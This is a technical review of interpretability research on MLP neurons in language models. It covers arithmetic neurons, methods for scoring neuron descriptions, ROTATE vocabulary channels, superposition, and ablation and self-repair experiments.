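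The tests gave each group many chances to succeed. A group with neurons in ten layers has 55 possible runs of neighbouring layers in its list, and passing on any of them was enough. To see how often groups would pass by luck, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups, keeping each neuron in its layer and each group the same size. In a smaller run with a million texts, the shuffled groups explained 2.9% of texts and the real ones 9.9%. So most of the coverage depends on which neurons are together. (The shuffled figure is for at least one layer and can't be compared with the 3.3% for twelve.)

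In the smaller run, when the researchers selected neurons by activation size alone, coverage fell to 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled groups. This strengthens the doubt about Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of neurons with transcoders, because that comparison kept the most active neurons rather than the most influential ones.

The 10.3% figure overstates how much of the model's behaviour researchers now understand. For most of the texts that count as explained, a group accounts for what the MLP neurons do in some of the 32 layers, while the other layers and all the attention heads work as usual. The interventions also affect only the last token, so the model can still use everything it computed at earlier positions. Knowing that a group is necessary and sufficient also doesn't show what each neuron in it contributes.

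The true figure could also be higher, because the search can miss a group if too few texts use it, if the scores don't pick out its neurons, or if its neurons work at different token positions. The Leiden algorithm also puts every neuron in only one group at each setting, so a neuron with several roles may be missing from some of the groups it belongs to. Adding more settings would not help much, since 14 of them gave 10.4%.

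The researchers had OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra classify 5,281 of the groups by function, using examples of the model's predictions with and without each group.

| Behaviour | Share of explained texts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Completing common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing a word | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing a split word | 6.0% | 8.0% |
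| Promoting a topic's vocabulary | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieving facts or computing | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Anything else | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Most of these groups affect local choices about wording and layout. One promotes "each" only when the phrase "each other" is coming. Another, made up of two neurons in layer 29, suppresses the word "fraction", which fits Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that suppression neurons work as ensembles. Few of the groups deal with grammar, but each of those applies to many texts.

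Retrieval and computation, which matter most for understanding how a model reasons, make up only 2.9% of the explained texts. That could mean reasoning rarely depends on just a few neurons. The low share could also come from the search method, which finds frequent behaviours more easily and looks only at the last token. The labels are rough, and the researchers treat them as an illustration of possible functions.

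### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Small groups of neurons can do arithmetic as well as choose between words. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than counting round a circle of twelve months.

The evidence comes from transplanting part of the residual stream from one text to another. When the researchers took the part that encodes the answer in the August question and moved it into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114, perhaps because sums of months never need a hundreds digit. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as with "twenty months after October", the transplant produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added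 correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

The addition happens mainly in layer 18. To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured what fraction of each neuron's output vector lies in the part of the residual stream that encodes the sum. The fraction was above 0.4 for 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, compared with about 0.06 for a random vector. Sixteen of these neurons also passed this test for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours.

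The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers set the other neurons in layer 18 to zero, and when they set only these 28 to zero. The results for months, weekdays and hours are from questions that go forward by at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
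| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. Accuracy without them is still well above chance, so other layers must be able to do part of the computation. When only the 28 remained, most of the extra addition mistakes involved large numbers, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons.

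These neurons divide the work between them, unlike the neurons after "an". They form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster represents the sum as an angle on a circle:

angle = 360° × sum / period

After dropping full turns, the angle for 18 + 4 = 22 is 72° on the circle with period 10, 144° with period 5, and 0° with period 2. If one neuron writes along the horizontal axis of the period-10 circle and another along the vertical axis, activations of 0.31 and 0.95 together give 72°, so no single neuron needs to represent the angle.

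The model needs several circles because neighbouring numbers are hard to tell apart on a circle with a large period. For example, 22 and 23 are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. Two of the 28 neurons form the period-2 cluster, and removing only them shifts probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

The gated design of these neurons helps them combine two numbers. In one neuron with period 5, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other input responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The product of the gate and the other input is large only when both conditions hold. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons split their inputs this way.

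Shilov and colleagues used these neurons to check their own scoring method. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 on addition problems and 14 of the 15 on weekdays. Their full search, which was not set to look for arithmetic, also found a group of eight addition neurons in layers 18 and 19.

Arora and colleagues found related neurons in the version of the model trained for chat. For each possible last digit, at least one neuron's influence on the answer closely tracked whether the sum ended in that digit. They searched for similar neurons for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 and found none, which makes it less likely that the last-digit result is an accident of searching through many neurons. The automatic description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions US presidents and years that end in 7.

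That neuron, like many of the 28, would be hard to classify by subject matter. One with period 10 responds the same way to "seven months after June", seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00. Its role is clear only in terms of the sum it helps compute. The 28 neurons were tested only on arithmetic, so they could also have other roles in ordinary text.

All three studies relied mainly on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and only the verb-agreement result was also checked in another family of models. Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism they found may not exist elsewhere.

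It is also unclear whether the real units are the neurons or the directions they write in. The two neurons with period 2 have almost parallel output vectors within the part of the stream that encodes the sum. One of them always has a negative activation there, so the two push in opposite directions along a single line, one for odd sums and one for even sums. A researcher could describe them as a group of two neurons or as one feature for whether the sum is odd. Shilov and colleagues likewise expect that some of their groups repeatedly push along one or two shared directions. In those cases, someone who prefers learned features can accept the whole result and regard the neurons as how the model computes the feature.

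## How much of a neuron's firing a description must cover

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automatically generated good descriptions of about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Cammarata, who worked on that study, has since re-examined a random 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of them have one main meaning.

Chance can't explain the gap. The margin of error for a sample of 500 is about 4 percentage points, and at the 2023 rate the sample would contain 8 or 9 clear neurons, but it contained 350. Both figures also come from the same model, so this is a better comparison than one between the 2023 figure and the audit of Qwen3-32B. However, the tools for finding descriptions and the standard a description has to meet both changed.

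### Four ways to measure the same description

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the 1% of tokens that fit its description, 3 on another 10% of tokens, and 0 on the rest. How much of its firing the description covers depends on the measure.

| Measure | Share the description covers |
|---|---|
| Tokens with the strongest activations | 100% |
| Variance of the activation | 53.5% |
| Sum of all activations | 25% |
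| Tokens on which the neuron fires | 9%, or 1 in 11 |

The variance figure uses the same formula as the tests for universal neurons. The neuron's total variance is 1.74, and 0.81 of that remains once we know which tokens fit the description. Variance gives strong activations extra weight because it squares them.

A researcher who looked only at the strongest examples would call this neuron clean, even though the description is wrong for most of the tokens on which it fires. Each time the neuron fires, it adds its activation times the same output vector to the residual stream, so the 25% is the share of its total push on the stream. This share would be the natural measure if every unit of push mattered equally, but weak pushes may not affect later layers.

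### How the 2023 study scored descriptions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used a procedure with three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives text excerpts on which the neuron fired strongly, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
2. **Simulate.** A language model receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
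3. **Score.** The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The square of the correlation is the share of variance that the predictions account for when rescaled to fit as well as possible, so a correlation of about 0.7 corresponds to about half of the variance. The 1.7% are the 5,203 neurons whose descriptions exceeded that level. The average score was much lower, at 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reanalysed the data.

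The score also depends on the test text. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain few tokens on which a given neuron is active. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that the OpenAI researchers therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix random excerpts with some of the excerpts that activate the neuron most. The 1.7% appears to come from these scores, because Atkinson and Feucht report that a top-and-random score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons, which leaves about 1.5% above it.

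This mixture favours descriptions of strong activations. On random text, a perfect simulator would score 0.73 for the invented neuron, just enough to pass. If the added excerpts raised the share of tokens that fit the description from 1% to 5%, the score would rise to 0.92, although the description would be no better. The 2023 standard was therefore already lenient about weak activations, yet very few neurons met it.

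A neuron with a single meaning can still get a low score. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* notes that a neuron could represent a concept that people have no word for. An inaccurate simulator can also make a neuron fail. If a perfect reader of the description would predict the neuron's firing with a correlation of 0.85, and the simulator's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with that reader's, the neuron would fail with a score of about 0.68, as long as the simulator's errors are unrelated to the neuron.

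A high score also has limits, because it measures only how well a description captures the relation between the text and the neuron's activation. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The same description would score equally well in both cases.

To judge a description by its effects, the researchers also developed an ablation score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved:

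ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron fixed at its mean)

The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. This is a better test of whether what a description leaves out matters, but it takes a lot of compute. The researchers mostly used correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute.

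### Better explanations or a looser standard

There is good evidence that better explainers could raise the 1.7%. OpenAI found that scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples to its description and revised it, and when a more capable model wrote the description. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Later systems can also run experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent for image models that proposes a meaning, creates images to test it, and revises its guess. For artificial neurons whose meaning the researchers knew, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to people's.

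Weak tools can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same tools could describe some directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL well. The OpenAI researchers also searched for such directions. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, although part of the high score comes from fitting the directions to the descriptions.

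Artificial units with known meanings allow a cleaner test of tools that describe neurons. Atkinson and Feucht describe one such test, in which a method called SASC recovered 88% of the meanings, and about 67% when the researchers restricted its text or added a lot of noise. They caution that the 88% may be inflated because the text came from the same dataset as the meanings. If a tool succeeds on most units designed to have one meaning but on few real neurons, the neurons are probably harder to describe.

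The change in standard could also explain much of the gap. Suppose the invented neuron has an activation of 3 on 30% of tokens instead of 10%. A perfect simulator would score only 0.55 on random text, so the description would fail the numerical threshold. A judge who asks for the neuron's main meaning could still give it the same description and count it as clear. Cammarata's central claim, as thezvi summarises it, allows for small offshoots and "some use of low-level activations". Cammarata could therefore be right about main meanings even if most descriptions would fail the 2023 test.

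Without two further measurements, we can't say how much of the increase from 1.7% to 70% comes from a better understanding of the neurons. Researchers could score the 2026 descriptions with the 2023 procedure, which would change only the descriptions. They could also ask judges to apply the 2026 standard to the 2023 descriptions, which would change only the standard.

### Descriptions that fit the examples but fail elsewhere

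Researchers knew before the OpenAI study that strong examples can mislead. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early Google language model. A neuron could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another.

This can happen even if the description fits the strongest examples perfectly. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on court judgments and on recipes. In a collection of legal documents, all its strongest examples will be legal, and new documents from the same collection will confirm the description. Only a collection that includes recipes would reveal the other half of the neuron's behavior. The illusion also affected combinations of neurons, so learned features need to be tested on different collections too.

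Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether each neuron fired on all and only the text that fitted its OpenAI description, and whether it had a causal role in how the model used the described concept. Even the highest-scoring descriptions made many errors on the first test, and their neurons showed little or no causal effect on the second. This is strong evidence that a score of 0.8 does not mean a description is nearly complete. It is weaker evidence against single-purpose neurons, because a neuron can have one clear purpose that its published description gets wrong.

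Many of the descriptions were too broad. The OpenAI paper credits Leo Gao with noticing this first, and with finding a neuron for "don't stop". Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", but is described as firing on "stop". If "stop" appears 20 times in 100,000 tokens and follows "don't" twice, the description covers both tokens on which the neuron fires but is wrong about the other 18. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would probably contain no "stop", so it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

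EleutherAI identifies a general weakness of simulation scoring, which is that it is better at detecting whether a description includes the cases where a unit fires than whether it excludes the cases where the unit doesn't. Random counterexamples do little to help. A good test needs near misses, such as "won't stop" and "the bus stop".

Huang and colleagues also objected that ordinary language is vague. Two judges may disagree, for example, about whether "words related to stopping" includes "pause". Huang and colleagues suggested that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better. Gurnee and colleagues' automatic tests for universal neurons come close to this, since each test gives a definite yes or no for every token. Such tests suit a neuron for one word much better than a neuron for an idea such as satisfaction with a bargain.

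### Splitting one neuron into channels

ROTATE, a more recent method introduced in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), is meant to list everything a neuron responds to, starting from its weights. The search uses no text, so the choice of text can't bias it, although the researchers used text afterwards to describe and test what it found.

The method multiplies a neuron's weight vector by the unembedding matrix and looks for high kurtosis among the resulting token values, as in the search for prediction neurons in GPT-2. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier research had linked to specific concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

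ROTATE therefore rotates a neuron's weight vector w to find a nearby vector v with high kurtosis, by minimising

loss = −λ × ln(1 + kurtosis of v's token values) + 1 − cosine(v, w)

The first term rewards a vector concentrated on a few tokens, the cosine keeps the vector close to the original neuron, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers call the resulting vector a vocabulary channel. They then mask the tokens that contributed most to its kurtosis and search again, 50 times for each weight vector. Together, the channels reconstruct the original vector with a cosine above 0.95.

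Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels of 100 random neurons in each of four layers. For each channel, a language model wrote a description, then 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the texts that fitted. They compared the channels with SAE features that pointed in directions similar to those of the neuron's weights. The table gives the share that passed.

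| Model and layer | ROTATE channels | Better SAE method | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

ROTATE did best in every layer, and it found the same channels from different starting points. Two simpler ways of splitting the weights did no better than chance on Gemma, so sorting tokens into groups isn't enough to explain the result. But in Gemma more than half the channels failed, and the random baseline passed about a fifth of the time, so a single pass is only modest evidence that a channel describes the neuron.

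The researchers also measured completeness, or how well the channels account for the neuron's whole range of activations. ROTATE scored between 0.49 and 0.60, the SAE methods between 0.36 and 0.49, and chance would give 0.20. Descriptions that combined a neuron's channels also won direct comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions based on its strongest examples. This supports Cammarata's complaint that poor explanations made neurons look less clear than they are. But the new descriptions may be better because they list more things, rather than because they find one meaning.

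### Several meanings or facets of one

Avrahamy and colleagues removed individual channels from a neuron's weights. With v scaled to length 1, the new weight vector is

w_new = w − (w · v) × v

Removing a channel disabled the neuron's response to the matching text, or its promotion of the matching concept, and left its other behaviour largely intact. The researchers take this as evidence that the channels cause parts of the neuron's behaviour. They rely on earlier research for the view that most neurons combine several concepts.

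A neuron's responses to two concepts can be separable even when the concepts are related. Suppose a neuron's input vector is 3 times a direction for Colorado plus 2 times a perpendicular direction for tornadoes. Removing the tornado part ends the response to tornadoes and leaves the response to Colorado at 3. If the perpendicular direction stood for Denver instead, removing it would likewise end the response to Denver and leave the response to Colorado at 3. The result depends on the angle between the directions, not on whether a person would group the two meanings together.

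The number of channels also does not show how many meanings a neuron has, because the researchers chose to run 50 searches on every weight vector. A neuron for one topic could produce separate channels for the topic's nouns, its verbs and the same words in Spanish. A method that looks for small groups of tokens may also miss a meaning that no group of tokens expresses, such as a position in the text.

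A neuron can't use its output channels separately, because its output vector is fixed. If that vector promotes words for both snow and mountains, a researcher can remove one of them, but otherwise the neuron promotes both whenever it fires. Its input channels can act separately, so one text can activate the neuron through the Colorado channel and another through the tornado channel.

ROTATE could still help decide between Cammarata's account and arbitrary packing. Two channels from the same neuron should be closer in meaning than channels from two random neurons if neurons grow by adding related things, but no closer if neurons combine unrelated things. Judges could rate how similar each pair is without knowing which pairs came from one neuron. Some distant pairs, such as "iy" and "do it yourself", would be consistent with Cammarata's account as long as other channels linked them.

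### What polysemantic neurons say about superposition

Even if most neurons turned out to have several unrelated meanings, this wouldn't prove superposition. Consider two gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, and two features:

A = (1, 1)

B = (1, −1)

The first neuron has an activation of 1 on either feature, so a researcher would call it polysemantic. A later layer can still read both features without error, because there are only two features for two neurons. Half the sum of the activations gives A, and half the difference gives B. If both features are active, the activations are (2, 0), and both readings are still 1. With three features in two neurons, no such method would recover all three exactly for every combination.

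The examples that activate the first neuron can't distinguish these cases. To do that, researchers would have to estimate how many features the layer represents, or show that features interfere with one another when they occur together. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata lists five possible reasons a neuron looks polysemantic: bad tools, bad explanations, a badly trained network, recursive generalization and superposition. The first two are failures of the researcher. The 30% of GPT-2 XL neurons in his sample without one main meaning therefore don't measure how much superposition the model has. The other 70% don't rule out superposition, because a neuron with one main meaning could still help represent many other features through its weaker activations.

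### A fair count

A count that both sides could accept would start with a random sample of neurons from every layer. A sample of five hundred is enough to estimate the overall share, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so the sample would include only about ten neurons from each. If seven of the ten were clear, that layer's margin of error would be nearly 30 percentage points.

The researchers would write each description from one set of texts and finalize it before anyone looked at a second set from different sources. Otherwise, they could keep widening the description to cover whatever the neuron fired on. For example, if a "Colorado" neuron fired on a tornado in Kansas, they could change its description to "places and weather in the American interior". If they had to finalize that wider description and test it on new text, it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires on a blizzard in Nebraska.

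The test texts would cover the full range of activations and include near misses, on which the neuron should stay inactive. Bricken and colleagues' division of the range into 11 equal intervals is a good example to follow. The researchers would also report how many tokens fall into each interval, so that readers could calculate any of the four measures above. Weak activations are worth testing because Ameisen and colleagues found that discarding them damages a model's predictions.

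In models with gated neurons, the researchers would judge a neuron's positive and negative activations (its two poles) separately, and report results for whole neurons as well as for poles.

Finally, the judges would score real neurons, random directions and mixed examples without knowing which was which. The Qwen3-32B audit also needs the mixed examples as a control.

Such a study would produce a percentage for each standard. The hypothetical neuron at the start would count as clear if a description had to cover half of the variance, but not if it had to cover half of the tokens on which the neuron fires.

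## Whether removing one neuron changes what the model does

A neuron can have a clear description and still make little difference to what the model does, as Huang and colleagues found for some of the best-described neurons in OpenAI's 2023 study. Conversely, neuron 3594 in layer 4 of GPT2-medium reduces the effect of an attention head, but Gurnee and colleagues don't describe the text that makes it fire.

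Ablation is the usual way to measure a component's importance (Li and Janson, 2024, *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*). The result of ablating a single neuron depends on the text, the value that replaces the neuron's activation, and how later components change in response.

### What evidence a claimed job needs

If a neuron suppresses a particular attention head on text in capital letters, path ablation should increase the norm of the head's output on that text. This increase would show that the neuron affects the head directly.

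The effect must also occur at activations that the neuron reaches on ordinary text, and the model's predictions should change, at least where the neuron fires. A neuron that fires on one token in 1,000 and lowers the loss by 0.5 each time lowers the average loss by only 0.0005, so it would look useless in an average over all tokens.

Finally, removing the neuron should have a larger or more specific effect than removing random neurons with outputs of similar size. A neuron with an activation of 3 and an output vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 6 to the residual stream. If a typical random neuron adds one of length 1.5, removing the random neuron will probably do less damage, regardless of what either neuron does. The control neurons should therefore come from the same layer and have similar firing rates, activations and output weights.

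### The "an" neuron

Miller and Neo (2023), in *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, studied how GPT-2 Large can choose "an" before it has written the word that follows. The model has 36 layers, each with 5,120 MLP neurons. When the prompt was a sentence about picking a pear followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it predicted "a".

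They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They ran the lemon text, replaced one layer's activations with those from the apple text, and measured how much of the difference this restored:

recovery = [D(patched) − D(lemon)] / [D(apple) − D(lemon)]

Here D is the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". If D is 2 for the apple text and −4 for the lemon text, a patch that raises the lemon text's D to −1 has a recovery of 50%. The logit of "a" would still be higher, so a high recovery doesn't necessarily mean the answer changes.

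Layers 0 and 31 stood out among the MLP layers. Layer 0 matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so the researchers concentrated on layer 31 and patched its neurons one at a time. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference. The whole layer recovered 49%, so the other 5,119 neurons together added nothing in this case.

The neuron's output weights explain the effect. Their dot product with the embedding of "an" is far higher than any other neuron's. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to compute its output logits, so the neuron raises the logit of "an" whenever it fires. It also promotes "An" and the versions without a leading space. A commenter on Miller and Neo's post suggested that this may be because these tokens have similar embeddings. The six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel have a different role, because they act after "an" is already in the text.

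To see whether this held more widely, the researchers ran the model on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. But "an" was the top prediction only about 1,500 times and occurred in the text about 12,000 times, so the model's top prediction was correct for at most one in eight occurrences. The neuron's activation therefore matches the model's predictions more closely than it matches the actual next token.

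A neuron's output weights alone can be a misleading guide to how closely its activation tracks the model's predictions. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 favours "though", but its activation was only loosely related to predictions of that word, partly because the neuron also promotes "however". The researchers then searched for pairs of a neuron and a token in which the neuron favours that token well above all others and no other neuron favours it as much. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation was strongly related to predictions of the token.

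Patching is good causal evidence, but here it comes from one pair of texts, and neuron 892 was the best of 5,120 candidates on that pair. The experiment also restored the neuron in a run where the model was going to write "a", so it didn't test whether removing the neuron would stop the model from writing "an". Several other neurons have output weights that favour "an", so the model might still write it without neuron 892.

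### Removing all universal neurons at once

Nandan and colleagues also used their five GPT-2 Small models to test whether recurring neurons matter and when they appear during training. The first version of their paper covers three checkpoints, and a revision from November 2025 covers five. In the first version, 4.74% of neurons were universal at the 0.5 threshold after 100,000 training steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. In the revision, the share was below 5% at 80,000 steps and rose later.

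More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in layers 3 to 5. If neurons gained and lost this status at random, about 6% would have stayed universal. These figures imply that at most about a third of the universal neurons at 200,000 steps had become universal since 100,000 steps.

The researchers then set the outputs of all the universal neurons to zero. This raised the loss and changed the next-token probabilities substantially, while removing all the non-universal neurons had a minimal effect. Because there are so few universal neurons, the gap per neuron is about 16 times as large as the gap between the totals. The paper's revised version also reports the loss per removed neuron.

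Even after dividing by the number of neurons, the comparison isn't fair, because the researchers did not match the two groups for activation size or weight norm. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights than others in their layer, so part of the difference could come from size. But universal neurons also fire less often, which would tend to reduce their effect, so it isn't clear how much a matched comparison would change the result.

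The result for non-universal neurons needs an independent check. If the control group really contained all of them, GPT-2 Small can lose about 94% of its MLP neurons with little damage. That is hard to reconcile with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that discarding weak activations in another model does considerable harm.

Removing the universal neurons in the first layer did far more damage than removing those in any other layer. Many first-layer universal neurons respond to individual words, so later layers may have lost information about the current token. The first MLP layer in GPT-2 Small also helps create the attention sink, and disturbing it could affect many heads at once. Nandan and colleagues did not separate these explanations. They also removed roughly 2,000 neurons at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that the model depends on any single neuron.

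### How later components hide the damage

Removing a component can also have little effect because later components compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. The redundancy among the six Llama neurons is different, because the remaining neurons were already pushing in the same direction as the removed one.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after removing single attention heads, not neurons. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the part of that logit that comes straight from the head's output:

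self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, removing it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

The researchers tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, using a million tokens of the Pile for most of them. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the head was removed.

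Part of the repair needs no response from any later neuron or head. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the final LayerNorm's divisor falls from S to S′ and all the remaining logits grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% drop in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Similarly, if removing a neuron that contributed 0.05 reduces the divisor by 0.2%, the logit falls by only about 0.02.

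Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers, LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this estimate as rough because the fraction is very noisy and they had to cap extreme values.

Neurons account for some of the remaining compensation, as Gurnee and colleagues suspected of suppression neurons. If a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. When researchers removed one head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, in more than 40% of cases a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

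But the neurons that do this repair vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, the researchers listed the ten neurons at each token that did the most to repair one head, and no neuron was on the list for more than 16% of tokens. They also suspect that about 40% of the last layer's neurons change slightly, in ways that largely cancel out.

A more speculative explanation is that each layer revises a provisional prediction in the residual stream, so if one component fails to do a task, a later component with the same ability can do it.

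Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because the most important heads still stand out when self-repair hides part of their effect. It is more of a problem for single neurons, because many have small effects to begin with. Comparing a neuron's direct effect with the effect of removing it helps distinguish an irrelevant neuron from one whose loss the model makes up for. However, the direct effect leaves out anything the neuron does through later components.

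### What to put in the neuron's place

Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers use resampling, which replaces the neuron's activation with one from another text. If the other text is of the same kind, we can use the activation's mean μ and standard deviation σ to calculate how much each method changes it. The table does this for two invented neurons, one with an activation of 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and one whose activation is always close to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

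| Replacement | Average squared change | Rarely active neuron | Always active neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | σ² | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Zero | σ² + μ² | 0.25 | 16.01 |
| Resampled value | 2σ² | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Zero and mean ablation give the same result for a neuron that is rarely active. For a neuron that is always active, zero ablation removes a constant that later layers may rely on, while mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only the variation around it. A researcher could therefore conclude from zero ablation that the neuron is essential and from mean ablation that it does nothing. These conclusions are compatible because the first is about the neuron's whole output and the second is only about its variation.

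Resampling also makes a neuron fire where it shouldn't. The rarely active neuron would lose almost all of its real activations and gain about as many false ones. If it normally turned off an attention head, the model would do worse both where the head was wrongly off and where it was wrongly on.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared the methods on real models. They replaced the values of a random half of the units inside the attention heads (unlike MLP neurons, these units have no activation function). They also tried setting each unit to its most common value, which they call peak ablation. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was the correct next token.

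| Replacement | Mistral 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60.1% | 55.1% |
| Most common value | 51.3% | 44.5% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 42.4% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 41.8% |
| Values from random characters | 27.0% | 26.0% |
| Values from random tokens | 26.1% | 27.5% |
| Values from generated text | 17.9% | 29.9% |

The first three replacements gave similar results, as expected for units that mostly vary around zero. Resampling did much more damage. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ablation harms a model both by removing information and by adding noise that takes it outside its normal range, and resampling adds the most noise. But in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, resampling with values from random tokens gave the lowest loss when the researchers replaced 90% of the units.

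The choice of ablation method also affects self-repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head in Pythia-160M and found that the LayerNorm divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens they examined when they used resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding LayerNorm fixed during the experiment.

Holding it fixed is sensible for a neuron that promotes a word, but it would hide most of what an entropy neuron does.

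### Which tests the known neurons have passed

None of the neurons with a well-described job has passed every test in full.

| Neuron or group | Isolated effect | Effect on ordinary text | Comparison with random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 3594 in layer 4, GPT2-medium | Yes, on one head | Yes on the head, untested on predictions | Random directions, for the weights only |
| Neuron 945 in layer 23, GPT2-medium | Yes, at imposed activations | Not tested by removal | 20 neurons, not matched for weights |
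| Six entropy neurons, GPT-2 Small | Yes, through LayerNorm | Yes, on loss | 100 neurons, not matched for size |
| Token frequency neurons, Pythia-410M | Yes, through the frequency axis | Yes, on loss | None matched for size |
| Suppression neurons for years, GPT2-medium | Estimated from weights | Firing pattern only | None by removal |
| Neuron 892 in layer 31, GPT-2 Large | Yes, on one pair of texts | Correlation only | The rest of its layer, unmatched |

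The best evidence that removing one neuron changes what the model does comes from the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, partly because they are in the last layer, where no later head or neuron can compensate for their loss.

The controls were especially unhelpful for neuron 945 because they excluded neurons with similarly large weights. Forcing any neuron with a long output vector to a high enough activation will lengthen the residual stream and raise the normalization divisor. A control with equally large weights would show how unusual neuron 945 is in changing the ranking of tokens so little.

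Later tests by Tighidet and colleagues partly fill this gap. In Llama-3-8B, the entropy neurons had smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights can't explain the result for that model, though higher activations could still explain it.

The missing test for neuron 3594 is to remove only its connection to the head and measure the next-token probabilities. The missing test for the year-suppressing neurons is to remove them together and compare the effect with that of removing equally large neurons from the same layers.

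Removing some single neurons does change the model's behaviour. Examples include the French neurons in Pythia and, when most other neurons in the same layers are off, the main name-copying neuron in Llama-3.1-8B.

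## Whether size, architecture and training change the share of clear neurons

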